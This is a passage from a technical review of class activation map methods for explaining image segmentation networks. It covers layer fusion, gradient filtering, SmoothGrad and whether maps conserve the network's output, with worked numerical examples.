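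Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use "noise" in another sense in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*. They find that shallow feature maps contain fine detail about the object mixed with "non-target noise", meaning activity outside the object. That definition suits their purpose of turning a classifier's maps into masks for weakly supervised segmentation, but not explanation, since the cars that Shetty and colleagues' network used to recognise road would count as noise.

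Researchers also disagree about where the noise is worst. Dong and colleagues find it in shallow layers, while Dekdegue and colleagues write that backpropagation amplifies it in deeper layers.

### Why combine layers at all

The usual reason for combining layers, given by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues in *LayerCAM*, is that earlier layers can supply detail that a classifier's coarse final map lacks. *Semantic Image Fusion* (2021), which uses class activation maps to blend photographs, notes that layers with higher resolution locate things better but reflect the class less accurately. A network's early filters respond to edges and textures, which occur in almost every object and in the background.

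Another weakness of shallow maps depends on object size. In the images of Han and colleagues, the shallow maps highlighted all of each small damage site but only the edges of large ones. The interior of a large bright spot is uniform, so a filter with a small receptive field does not respond to it. The deep maps covered the large sites but blurred their outlines.

All of this comes from classifiers, where resolution falls steadily towards the output. In a U-Net, resolution falls until the bottleneck and then rises, so the late decoder layers have both a fine grid and a close connection to the class. However, their maps tend to resemble the output mask, so aggregating layers may still be useful. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* reports that maps from the final decoder layers were uninformative, and its explanations come from the encoder and bottleneck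 instead.

Skip connections are a better reason than resolution to combine layers in a U-Net, because encoder maps can recover some of what a bottleneck map leaves out. This affects how faithful the combined map is, while higher resolution mostly affects how sharply it outlines the object.

### LayerCAM

Jiang and colleagues designed LayerCAM so that it would give usable maps at every depth. Like HiResCAM, it weights each activation by the gradient at its own position, but it first sets negative gradients to zero. With $g_{ij}^k$ for the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation $A_{ij}^k$, the map at a given layer is

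$$L_{ij}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij}^k)\, A_{ij}^k\right)$$

For a segmentation network, the class score is again the sum or mean of the logits over the target region.

Position-by-position weights matter more in shallow layers than in deep ones. For example, a channel that detects vertical edges is active on both the object and lamp posts behind it. Grad-CAM gives the channel a single weight, so it brightens all those edges equally. LayerCAM weights each position separately, so it can brighten only the edges where the gradient is positive.

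However, dropping the negative gradients can make a position look important for the class even when its channels' contributions cancel out. Suppose two channels both have an activation of 3 at some position, with gradients of 2 and −2. HiResCAM gives 6 − 6 = 0, but LayerCAM gives 6, even though raising both activations equally would leave the score unchanged. LayerCAM also discards the positive product of a negative activation and a negative gradient. Negative activations can occur in the crack-tip U-Net because it uses the LeakyReLU, a variant of the ReLU that lets small negative values through.

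LayerCAM then has to merge the maps from its several layers. The values in shallow maps are often small, so it raises them before merging. TorchCAM, a software library of class activation methods, does this with the hyperbolic tangent and a factor of 2. LayerCAM then keeps the largest value at each position:

$$L_{ij}^c = \max_l \, \tanh\left(2\, \hat{L}_{ij}^{c,l}\right)$$

Here $\hat{L}^{c,l}$ is the map of layer $l$, enlarged to the common size and scaled to between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent raises weak values proportionally more than strong ones: 0.1 becomes 0.20 and 0.5 becomes 0.76, while the peak of 1 drops slightly to 0.96. This makes faint positions in a layer's map easier to see, whether or not they are relevant to the class.

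### Sums, averages and the choice of scale

A plainer rule is to add the maps up. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* combines the maps of several blocks of a U-Net, where a block is a group of layers that work at the same resolution. It defines the combined map as

$$L^{c,[l_1,\dots,l_n]} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i \, L^{c,l_i}, \qquad \beta_i = 1$$

With weights of 1, the formula gives a sum rather than the average the text describes, which would need weights of $1/n$. The two differ only by a constant factor, which disappears when the finished map is rescaled for display. It matters more whether each block's map is scaled to the range from 0 to 1 before the maps are added or only the total is scaled.

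For example, suppose a deep layer gives two positions the values (10, 2) and a shallow layer gives them (0.1, 0.3). The deep map is highest at the first position and the shallow map at the second. Their raw sum is (10.1, 2.3), which is almost the same as the deep map. If we first divide each map by its own maximum, we get (1, 0.2) and (0.33, 1), which average to about (0.67, 0.60). The table adds two other rules and shows each result rescaled to a maximum of 1, as it would be for display.

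| Rule | Result | Rescaled for display |
|---|---|---|
| Add the raw maps | (10.1, 2.3) | (1, 0.23) |
| Multiply the raw maps | (1.0, 0.6) | (1, 0.60) |
| Divide each map by its maximum, then average | (0.67, 0.60) | (1, 0.90) |
| Divide each map by its maximum, then take the larger value | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The second position can be dim or as bright as any in the image without any change to the network, because normalisation determines how much each layer contributes.

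One argument for normalising layers before summing them is that they differ in size. An encoder that halves the height and width of its grid four times starts with 256 times as many positions as it has at the end. If the elementwise products in the shallowest and deepest layers add up to the same total, a typical value in the shallowest layer is 256 times smaller. That layer would then contribute very little to a raw sum, regardless of how much the network relies on it.

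But dividing by the maximum overcorrects by giving every layer the same peak. Even if a layer hardly affects the class, its faint and possibly meaningless pattern gets stretched to full brightness. Neither scale measures how much a layer matters. Adding the layers' maps can also count the same information more than once, because that information passes through one layer after another.

*Semantic Image Fusion* combines the three coarsest layers of its classifier after scaling each map as $(z - \min z)/(\max z - \min z)$. When the smallest value in a map is zero, which is common after a ReLU, this scaling is the same as dividing by the maximum. Otherwise, it also removes any constant background level. In the example, the scaled maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their average is 0.5 at both positions.

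Layers can also be weighted individually. gcpds-image-segmentation's *Source code for image_segmentation.class_activation_maps.fusion_cam* measures the average strength of each layer's map inside the mask, divides these strengths by the largest of them, and turns them into weights with a softmax. If none of the strengths is negative, they then lie between 0 and 1, so no layer can get more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. With two layers, a map that is blank inside the mask still gets a weight of 0.27, against 0.73 for the other. The rule also favours layers whose maps are strong on the object, which builds plausibility into the method. A layer whose map showed that the network relies on something next to the object would get less weight.

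### Using one layer to check another

A maximum can highlight a position where only one layer has a high value, while multiplication requires high values in all of them. *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* argues that background noise obscures shallow features in ordinary fusion, and it multiplies shallow and deep feature maps element by element instead. The relative scale of the two maps doesn't matter, because multiplying one map's values by 100 multiplies the whole product by 100, which rescaling removes.

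Multiplying two maps gives zero wherever either map is zero. Dekdegue and colleagues criticize an earlier method for this reason, since it can erase regions that the model used. In a U-Net, evidence that reached the output only through a skip connection may be absent from the bottleneck's map, in which case multiplying by that map would remove what the encoder's map was supposed to add.

Han and colleagues use a deep map as a gate. They add up the maps of the first four stages of their classifier and leave out the fifth, because it blurred the boundaries. They then add the grey values of the original photograph, to fill in the interiors of large damage sites, and keep only the positions where the map of the final layer exceeds a threshold. With $I$ for the photograph and $t$ for the threshold, the result is

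$$L_{ij} = \begin{cases} I_{ij} + \sum_{l=1}^{4} L_{ij}^{l} & \text{if } L_{ij}^{\text{deep}} \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This makes sense for finding damage, which shows up as bright spots on a dark background. It would be misleading as an explanation, though, since a pixel inside the gate is bright in the map partly because it is bright in the photograph. The map would look much the same even if the network had ignored that pixel.

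*Poly-CAM* (2022) also combines several layers but doesn't use backpropagated gradients, so its maps don't contain gradient noise. Eigen-CAM and Score-CAM maps can also be combined across layers, since a sum or a maximum works on any set of maps. The scale of the maps still matters when combining them, however their weights were computed.

### Cutting off small gradients

Dong and colleagues object to the idea that only LayerCAM is suited to shallow layers, a view they attribute to its designers. They keep Grad-CAM's single weight per channel and clean up the gradients before averaging them. Their assumption is that a larger positive gradient marks a more important feature and contains less noise. In each channel of each layer, they set a threshold $\delta$ at a chosen percentile of the positive gradients and replace everything below it with zero:

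$$\tilde{g}_{ij}^{k,l} = \begin{cases} g_{ij}^{k,l} & \text{if } g_{ij}^{k,l} \geq \delta^{k,l} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They average what is left to get the channel's weight, build a map for each layer, enlarge the maps and add them up:

$$L^c = \sum_l \mathrm{Up}\left(\sum_k \left(\frac{1}{Z_l} \sum_{u,v} \tilde{g}_{uv}^{k,l}\right) A^{k,l}\right)$$

At the lowest setting, the threshold removes only the negative gradients. Higher settings also remove the smallest positive ones, but this may change little. For example, a channel with the gradients −3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 1 and 3 has a mean of 0.33. Setting the −3 to zero raises the mean to 0.83. A threshold at the 20th percentile also sets the 0.1 to zero, and the mean becomes 0.82. Nearly all of the change in this example comes from ignoring evidence against the class, which Grad-CAM++ already did.

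The threshold is also set separately for each channel. A channel with tiny gradients everywhere keeps the same share of them as a channel with large ones, so the filter can't remove a channel that is irrelevant as a whole. Dong and colleagues recommend choosing the percentile by how well the resulting masks match the labelled objects. That is reasonable for making masks, but it favours maps that look plausible and may hide context that an explanation should reveal.

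The same cut-off can be applied to LayerCAM, where its effect is more visible. Grad-CAM averages a channel's remaining gradients and applies the result across the whole grid, but in LayerCAM, deleting the gradient at one position removes the channel's contribution there.

### Spreading gradients over a neighbourhood

To deal with the scatter from max-pooling, Han and colleagues take the gradients just before a pooling step, average them over each pooling square, and give every position in the square that average. This is the same operation as the window in Seg-XRes-CAM, applied at every stage with a window the size of the pooling square.

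Suppose a square contains the activations 5, 4, 4 and 1, and the gradient is 8 at the position with the 5 and 0 at the others. Elementwise weighting gives the products 40, 0, 0 and 0, so only one position appears in the map. Averaging gives every position a gradient of 2. The products are then 10, 8, 8 and 2, so the whole square appears.

Three of those positions had no effect on the score under a small change. One could still defend giving gradient to the 4s, because one of them would become the maximum if the 5 dropped to 3, and the original gradient doesn't reflect this. That reason hardly applies to the 1, which would matter only if all three other values fell below it, yet equal sharing gives it the same gradient as the rest.

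Averaging also limits how much class-specific information the finer grid can add. The averaged gradients have only one value per pooling square, so they are as coarse as the layer after pooling. Any finer detail in the map comes from the activations, which are the same for every class. The map may therefore trace an object's edge closely without providing any evidence that the network used that edge rather than the pixels next to it.

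### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, tackles the sensitivity to small changes in the input. It adds random noise to the image several times, computes the gradients for each noisy copy and averages them. Write $g_v(x)$ for the gradient of the score with respect to input pixel $v$, computed on the image $x$. For $N$ noisy copies $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the value of the map at that pixel is

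$$S(v) = \frac{g_v(x_1) + \dots + g_v(x_N)}{N}$$

Spagnolo and colleagues adapted this to a three-dimensional U-Net that segments multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. They wanted to explain one lesion at a time, so their target region $M$ is the set of voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, in that lesion. Their basic version averages the gradients over the lesion as well as over the noise. With $g_v^u$ for the gradient of the logit at lesion voxel $u$ with respect to input voxel $v$, and $|M|$ for the number of voxels in the lesion, it is

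$$S_M(v) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{u \in M} \frac{g_v^u(x_1) + \dots + g_v^u(x_N)}{N}$$

They used 50 noisy copies, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. They had rescaled the scans to a standard deviation of 1, so the noise is about a twentieth of the normal variation in brightness, assuming they added it after rescaling. The network takes two kinds of scan as input, and each gets its own map.

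Averaging over the lesion tends to give smaller values in larger lesions, because an input voxel mostly affects the lesion voxels near it and the average includes many values close to zero. If an input voxel has a gradient of 1 for ten lesion voxels and 0 for the others, its average is 1 in a lesion of ten voxels and 0.1 in a lesion of a hundred. Spagnolo and colleagues wanted to compare values between lesions, so they replaced the average over the lesion with the gradient that has the largest absolute value, keeping its sign. The input voxel then gets a value of 1 in both cases. They still average over the noisy copies.

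This change requires much more computation. The gradient of a sum needs only one backward pass, so the averaged version takes 50 passes for a lesion of any size. Finding the largest gradient requires computing the gradients for each lesion voxel separately. The smallest lesions in the study, at 5 cubic millimetres or five voxels, therefore take 250 passes, and a lesion of a thousand voxels takes 50,000.

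SmoothGrad produces a map of gradients at the input and uses no feature maps, so it isn't a class activation map. Smooth Grad-CAM++ applies the same averaging within a class activation map, using the gradients at a chosen layer over noisy copies of the image. TorchCAM's *Interpretability methods* lists defaults of four copies and a standard deviation of 0.3. However, TorchCAM's published source code uses the averages only to compute the Grad-CAM++ factor, then multiplies that factor by the positive gradients from the last noisy copy alone. Lerma and Lucas found that this factor is usually close to one half. The library's version may therefore do much less smoothing than users would expect from its name, and its output depends on one random draw.

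### Filtering the finished map

Dekdegue and colleagues filter the map itself. Fusion-CAM starts from a Grad-CAM map and sets the lowest $\theta$ percent of its values to zero:

$$L_{\text{filtered}}(p) = \begin{cases} L(p) & \text{if } L(p) \geq T_\theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is a position and $T_\theta$ is the value at that percentile. They argue that low values typically belong to irrelevant background. The filter cannot test this, and it removes about the same share of positions from every image, however much of the image the network used. It therefore removes positions that the network uses only a little along with those it does not use at all.

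The filtered map then goes into a combination with a Score-CAM map of the same classifier, so Fusion-CAM merges two methods rather than several layers. It first weights each map by the score that the classifier gives to the image when only the highlighted parts are visible, minus the score for a black image. A final step compares two weighted maps at each position. If their values there are $a$ and $b$, the result is

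$$L = S \max(a, b) + (1 - S)\,\frac{a + b}{2}, \qquad S = 1 - |a - b|$$

This rule gives its largest boost where the maps partly disagree, although Dekdegue and colleagues say that it reinforces positions where they agree. If $d$ is the absolute difference between $a$ and $b$, the rule adds $d(1-d)/2$ to their mean. The added amount is zero when the values are equal and largest when they differ by 0.5. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.72, while two values of 0.6 give 0.6.

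### What averaging can and cannot remove

The usual argument for averaging several maps is statistical. Suppose each of $n$ maps shows the true importance of a position plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/n$, so the typical error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which means averaging four maps would halve it.

Maps from different layers of one network are unlikely to have independent errors. They describe the same image, and backpropagation computes the gradients of a shallow layer from those of the layers after it. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

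$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{L}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With four maps and a correlation of 0.6, this gives a variance of $\sigma^2 (1 + 1.8)/4 = 0.70\,\sigma^2$. The typical error falls by only about 16%, compared with 50% for independent errors. Adding more layers would help little, because the variance cannot fall below $0.6\,\sigma^2$. The correlation of 0.6 is invented for illustration, and the real value depends on the network and the layers.

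Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the maps share. If the gradients miss a feature because of saturation near the output, the gradients at every earlier layer on that path will miss it too, and so will their average. The agreement between layers may even make the error more convincing.

Taking the maximum, by contrast, selects large positive errors. If the true importance is zero and four maps have independent, normally distributed errors, the largest of the four values is on average about one standard deviation above zero. Maximum fusion can therefore brighten the background, which may be one reason to clean up shallow maps before fusing them this way.

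In SmoothGrad, the random draws really are independent, so with 50 copies the variation from one run to the next is about seven times smaller than with one copy. But the average settles on something other than the gradient of the original network. For Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla y(x + \varepsilon)\bigr] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[y(x + \varepsilon)\bigr]$$

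The right-hand side is the gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over noisy versions of the image. SmoothGrad estimates this gradient, and using more noisy copies only makes the estimate more precise.

A single ReLU shows how SmoothGrad can differ from the plain gradient. If the ReLU's input is −0.01, its gradient is zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 pushes the input above zero in about 42% of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives an average gradient of about 0.42. That may be more useful than zero, since the unit was close to switching on. If the input is −1, practically no copy rises above zero and SmoothGrad also gives zero, so it can't correct saturation that extends much further than the noise. More noise would reach further, but the result would describe the network's behaviour on images less like the original.

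## What mathematical analysis can guarantee

Because the arithmetic a network uses to compute its logits is known, we can work out without an experiment whether the values in a heatmap are the ones the network adds up. They match exactly for one kind of classifier, but only partly for a segmentation network. Even an exact match doesn't show how the network's output would change if part of the image changed.

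### HiResCAM's guarantee

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights only locations that the network used, on two conditions. The user must apply it at the last convolutional layer, and a single fully connected layer must follow. A fully connected layer computes a weighted sum with a separate weight for every activation, so the score of class $c$ is

$$S^c = b^c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^{k,c} A_{ij}^k$$

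where $b^c$ is the bias, a constant. The gradient of this score with respect to $A_{ij}^k$ is the weight $w_{ij}^{k,c}$, whatever the image. HiResCAM's product of gradient and activation is therefore the same term that the network adds to the score. Setting all the activations at a position to zero changes the score by exactly the map's value there. The whole map adds up to the score minus the bias.

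Grad-CAM replaces the weights of a channel by their average $\bar{w}$, so the channel contributes $\bar{w} \sum A$ to the map's total instead of $\sum wA$. Over a grid of $Z$ positions, the error is

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} A_{ij} - \bar{w} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} = Z \, \mathrm{Cov}(w, A)$$

Grad-CAM's total is correct only if weights and activations are uncorrelated across the grid, and training doesn't ensure this. Even then, the values at individual positions can be wrong. With weights of 1 and 3 and an activation of 2 at both positions, the true contributions are 2 and 6, but Grad-CAM averages the weights and gives 4 and 4.

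To measure Grad-CAM's error in practice, Draelos and Carin trained two classifiers that meet the conditions, using photographs of 20 kinds of object. They then calculated the Euclidean distance between each map and the true contributions. In one network, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's was zero for every class, as the proof implies, because they used HiResCAM's own products as the true contributions.

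The guarantee applies to positions in the layer's grid, not to the blocks of pixels they fill in the heatmap. In *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) estimated how large an area of the image each position in the classifier VGG-16 depends on. A pixel's influence fell off with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, twice the width of a cell in the heatmap. A map that is exact on the grid can therefore still show locations in the image too precisely. Kim and colleagues spread each cell's value over a bell curve of the estimated width.

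### What remains of it in a decoder

A segmentation network has a layer that meets HiResCAM's conditions, but the map at that layer is of little use. The U-Net's final 1×1 convolution computes each logit as a weighted sum of the activations at that pixel. Elementwise weighting of the convolution's input therefore gives the exact contributions, and every position outside the target region $M$ gets zero. A map for a car can highlight only pixels inside the car's region, even if the network used the road to detect the car. This may partly explain why *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* found the last decoder layers uninformative.

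Users more often compute the map at the bottleneck. In the original U-Net, thirteen convolutional layers follow the bottleneck, including the four that enlarge the grid, and eight of the thirteen feed into a ReLU. Draelos and Carin say their proof doesn't cover such cases. They know of no gradient-based method that produces consistently class-specific maps and has this guarantee for every network and layer. Rheude and colleagues support their U-Net version with example heatmaps but offer no proof.

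A weaker result does carry over. A network of ReLUs behaves like a linear function until a change is large enough to switch a unit on or off. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, use this to prove that at any layer of a classifier whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs,

$$S^c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} A_{ij}^k + \epsilon$$

The remainder $\epsilon$ is the sum of the biases of all later layers, each multiplied by the gradient of the score at the unit that the bias feeds. Fu and colleagues computed it for 1,000 images. At the last spatial layer of five well-known classifiers, it was small on average compared with the score, but it was large in shallow layers.

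They did not test segmentation networks. The remainder could well be large there, because thirteen layers of biases follow the bottleneck. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages stored during training, also adds constants. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) reports that these are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

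With a decoder, a position's value also need not equal the drop in output when that position is removed. For example, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 3)$ with both activations at 2 has an output of 1 and a gradient of 1 for each activation. Each product of activation and gradient is therefore 2, and the two products plus the bias of −3 add up to 1, as the formula requires. But removing either activation lowers the output by only 1, to 0. In HiResCAM's setting, removing an activation whose product is 2 would lower the output by 2.

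### Conservativeness for a pixel and for a region

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues make the total itself the test of a method. They start from Extended-CAM, the classifier method of Kim and colleagues, which aims for a map whose values add up to the class score. In a segmentation network every output pixel $(r,s)$ has its own logit and so its own map. The map is conservative if its values, summed over all positions $(i,j)$, equal that logit:

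$$\sum_{i,j} L_{ij,rs}^c = y_{rs}^c$$

A region's map $L_{ij}^c$ is the sum of its pixels' maps, so its total should equal the total logit:

$$ \sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^c = \sum_{(r,s) \in M} y_{rs}^c$$

If a region has two pixels with logits 5 and 3, the pixels' maps should sum to 5 and 3, and the region's map should sum to 8. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues write that the pixel and region levels depend on each other. Correct pixel totals guarantee a correct regional total, but incorrect pixel totals of 6 and 2 would also give 8. A check on regional totals therefore guarantees correct pixel totals only if it covers every possible region, including single pixels.

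They wanted this property because they had trained U-Nets on driving scenes with 1, 3 and 25 spectral bands and wished to compare what the networks used. A value of 2 stands for the same amount of logit in any two conservative maps. They argue that comparing maps from different layers or networks is questionable without such a common unit.

The benefit disappears when software rescales each map to the range from 0 to 1, as it usually does. We can multiply any map with a nonzero total by a constant that corrects the total, and the rescaled map will look the same on the screen. A wrong total is therefore an error in the map's values, but it doesn't by itself show that the picture is wrong.

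### How the usual methods fail

Seg-Grad-CAM inherits the error that Grad-CAM introduces by averaging gradients, and its error for a region is the sum of the errors for the region's pixels. Seg-XRes-CAM averages gradients over windows instead of the whole grid. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues object that any such pooling prevents the map's values from adding up to the correct total, but this objection doesn't apply when each window covers only one position.

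Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also examine Relevance-CAM, which uses no gradients. It relies on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Relevance-CAM adds up the relevance in each channel and uses the sum as the channel's weight. They attribute the failure to this pooling, but pooling alone preserves the total. The total changes when the method multiplies the weight by the feature map. For example, a channel with a total relevance of 5 and activations that add up to 10 contributes 50 to the map rather than 5.

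Score-CAM takes its weights from the class scores of masked images. The network doesn't use these weights to compute a logit, so the map's total has no guaranteed relation to the logit. In the original version, the weights are positive and add up to one, so the map's total must lie between the smallest and largest channel totals. If all activations are positive, the map's total is also positive and cannot equal a negative logit.

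These arguments are algebraic. They show that the totals need not match, without measuring how far off they are in a trained network. And a method can pass the test while keeping the fault that made averaging suspect. Fu and colleagues designed XGrad-CAM to conserve the score as nearly as possible with one weight per channel, averaging the gradients in proportion to the activations:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{u,v} A_{uv}^k} \, \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

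Multiplying this weight by the channel's total activation gives the sum of the elementwise products, so XGrad-CAM's total is the same as HiResCAM's. In the earlier 2 by 2 example, XGrad-CAM gives 1.6 at the top left and 0.4 at the bottom right. These add up to the correct total of 2, but the peak is still at the top left, where the gradient is zero.

Clipping also makes the total wrong. If a map has the values 5 and −2, they add up to 3, but a ReLU turns the −2 into zero and raises the total to 5. The clipped map overstates the support for the class and hides the evidence against it. Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM has this problem even where its unclipped values would add up exactly. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, citing the 2023 journal version of Extended-CAM, criticise Kim and colleagues for suggesting the same clipping. But in the 2020 version, Kim and colleagues report that their formula worked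 best without any ReLU.

The 2025 paper's one visual example is the road-markings map that highlighted nearly the whole scene when gradients were averaged. The network was the U-Net with 25 spectral bands, and the map came from an early encoder layer that a skip connection links to the last decoder block. When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues instead weighted each activation by its own gradient, they got a map they call more meaningful.

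They rightly add that a map can look more reasonable without being conservative. Removing the average was bound to darken any position that the target pixels can't depend on. The improvement therefore confirms the algebra about averaging but provides little evidence about the total. Fu and colleagues also found the largest remainders in a classifier at an early layer.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues conclude that none of these maps is reliable enough for comparing their three networks. They directly inspect the activations and weights of the final layer, along with the activations of that early encoder layer. At the final layer, the logit is a weighted sum, so there is no need to choose an attribution method. This shows which features the network combined, but not what in the image produced them.

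### Why max-pooling and concatenation matter

When applied to segmentation, Extended-CAM becomes elementwise weighting without clipping. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues argue that it is still not conservative in general, because that would require a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation built from gradients) to approximate the nonlinear layers well. They say this condition doesn't generally hold for networks with max-pooling and concatenation, such as the U-Net.

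This seems too strong as a statement about totals. If multiplying all of a function's inputs by any positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, the products of gradient and input add up exactly to the output. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that networks with piecewise-linear activations and linear pooling scale in this way if they have no biases. Max-pooling scales too, because doubling four numbers doubles the largest of them. In the earlier pooling square, with activations 5, 4, 4 and 1, the 5 receives the whole gradient of 1, so the products add up to the pooled value. However, max-pooling makes the straight-line approximation fragile, because it holds only while the same activation stays the largest. In a standard U-Net, this affects maps from the encoder, because no pooling follows the bottleneck.

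Concatenation places the encoder's feature maps next to the decoder's without changing any values. It matters because it brings in the skip paths, which a map computed at the bottleneck leaves out.

### Missing paths and double counting

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from a trained network. Suppose an encoder unit has the value $e = 1$. The bottleneck computes $d = 3e = 3$, and a skip connection carries $e$ directly to the decoder, which computes the output

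$$y = 2e + d = 5$$

At the bottleneck, the gradient of $y$ with respect to $d$ is 1, and gradient times activation gives 3, which omits the 2 that came through the skip connection. At the encoder, a small increase in $e$ raises the output by twice that amount through the skip connection and three times that amount through the bottleneck, so the gradient is 5 and gradient times activation also gives 5.

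Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the gradient between two units is the sum over all paths that connect them. The encoder's value therefore already includes the path through the bottleneck.

| What goes into the map | Total (the output is 5) |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 3 |
| Encoder | 5 |
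| Average of encoder and bottleneck | 4 |
| Sum of encoder and bottleneck | 8 |
| Skip copy (2) plus bottleneck (3) | 5 |

The last row treats the value passed through the skip connection as a separate variable, the skip copy. Its gradient is 2, because changing only the copy does not change the bottleneck. Software returns 5 for the gradient at the encoder layer, so to get 2 the user has to take the gradient where the copy enters the decoder.

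Adding layers covers missing paths when every path from the image to the output crosses exactly one of the chosen sets of activations. If a path crosses none of them, the map misses it, and if it crosses two, the map counts it twice. In a U-Net with four skip connections, the four skip copies and the bottleneck together meet this condition. For a decoder whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the result of Fu and colleagues then gives

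$$Y_M^c = \sum_{l=1}^{4} \sum \frac{\partial Y_M^c}{\partial S^l} \odot S^l + \sum \frac{\partial Y_M^c}{\partial B} \odot B + \epsilon$$

where $Y_M^c$ is the total logit over the target region, $S^l$ is the copy carried by the $l$-th skip connection, $B$ stands for the bottleneck's feature maps, the inner sums run over all channels and positions, and $\epsilon$ contains the decoder's biases.

The usual way of aggregating maps doesn't meet the condition. The crack-tip study sums maps from several blocks of a U-Net, where each encoder block feeds the next. If all four encoder blocks and the bottleneck are summed, evidence that passes through the bottleneck is counted five times, while evidence that leaves by the first skip connection is counted once. The actual imbalance will differ because the study chose Grad-CAM++, which isn't conservative. The study suggests that skip connections may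 make the features more complex and less localised, and that the heatmaps may lose some of this complexity.

Taking the maximum, as LayerCAM does, gives 5 in the illustration, but so does using the encoder alone. A map from the first encoder block is enough to cover every path, since everything the decoder receives has passed through that block. The reason to combine this map with deeper ones must therefore be some other problem with shallow layers, such as the large remainder.

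Srinivas and Fleuret found a way to combine all the layers of a ReLU network without counting anything twice. They take gradient times input at the image and add, for each later layer, only what that layer's own biases contribute. For an input $x$ and biases $b$, the output is exactly

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

If the bottleneck in the illustration had a bias of 1, so that $d = 3e + 1$, the output would be 6 and the encoder's product would still be 5. The bottleneck would add only its bias of 1, because the encoder's product already contains the 3. But FullGrad, the heatmap that Srinivas and Fleuret build from this formula, is only approximate. It takes absolute values and rescales each component map to between 0 and 1 before adding the maps, and after either step the total is no longer exact.

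### What a correct total leaves open

Even a conservative map can be badly wrong about the effect of changing a region. In the pooling square with 5, 4, 4 and 1, the map assigns the whole output of 5 to the first position. Erasing that activation lowers the output by only 1, because one of the 4s takes its place. Erasing the first three activations lowers it by 4, and erasing all four lowers it by 5, which matches the map's total. In a ReLU network without biases, a correct total guarantees only the effect of removing everything, because it doesn't constrain how the sum is divided among the parts.

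Ancona and colleagues turn this into a graded test called Sensitivity-n, which requires that the map's values for any $n$ features add up to the fall in the output when those features are removed together. Conservativeness is roughly the case where $n$ includes every feature. They also covered parts of an image with grey squares and found that the size of the squares strongly affected which regions seemed important. Only larger squares brought out the main subject. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a bicycle, which is still recognisable when any single pixel is removed but not when a wheel is. A heatmap has one number per position, so it can predict the effect of removing every possible region only if the effects of removing individual positions add up.

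The cause is that gradients are local, and saturation shows this most clearly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) considers a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, which Srinivas and Fleuret write as $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition adds up to the correct output by assigning the entire 1 to a constant in the formula and nothing to $x$, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

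If a road logit depended on a nearby car in this way, a map could have the right total and yet assign little or no importance to the car. Erasing the car could still change the label, as it did for many of the road images that Shetty and colleagues edited.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) distinguishes sensitivity from attribution, which people often confuse. Sensitivity is how fast the output changes with an input, in units of output per unit of input. Attribution is how much of the output an input contributes, in units of output. For $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ with both inputs at zero, the gradient is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, but the whole output of 1 comes from $\cos(X_2)$. Gradient times input is zero for both inputs, so it accounts for none of the output.

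### One requirement among several

Fu and colleagues treat conservation as one of four properties that a map should have. Their version of sensitivity requires each channel's contribution to the map to equal the drop in the score from removing that channel. Continuity requires similar maps for nearly identical images with nearly identical outputs. Implementation invariance requires the same map for any two networks that always give the same output. Even a perfectly conservative map could lack both continuity and implementation invariance. According to Fu and colleagues, gradient-based class activation maps generally violate continuity, and they violate implementation invariance because the result depends on the chosen layer.

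Some of these requirements conflict. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that for piecewise-linear functions, no map can in general both account for the full output and depend only on the linear function that applies near the input. This is because a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a constant, while the map has only $D$ values.

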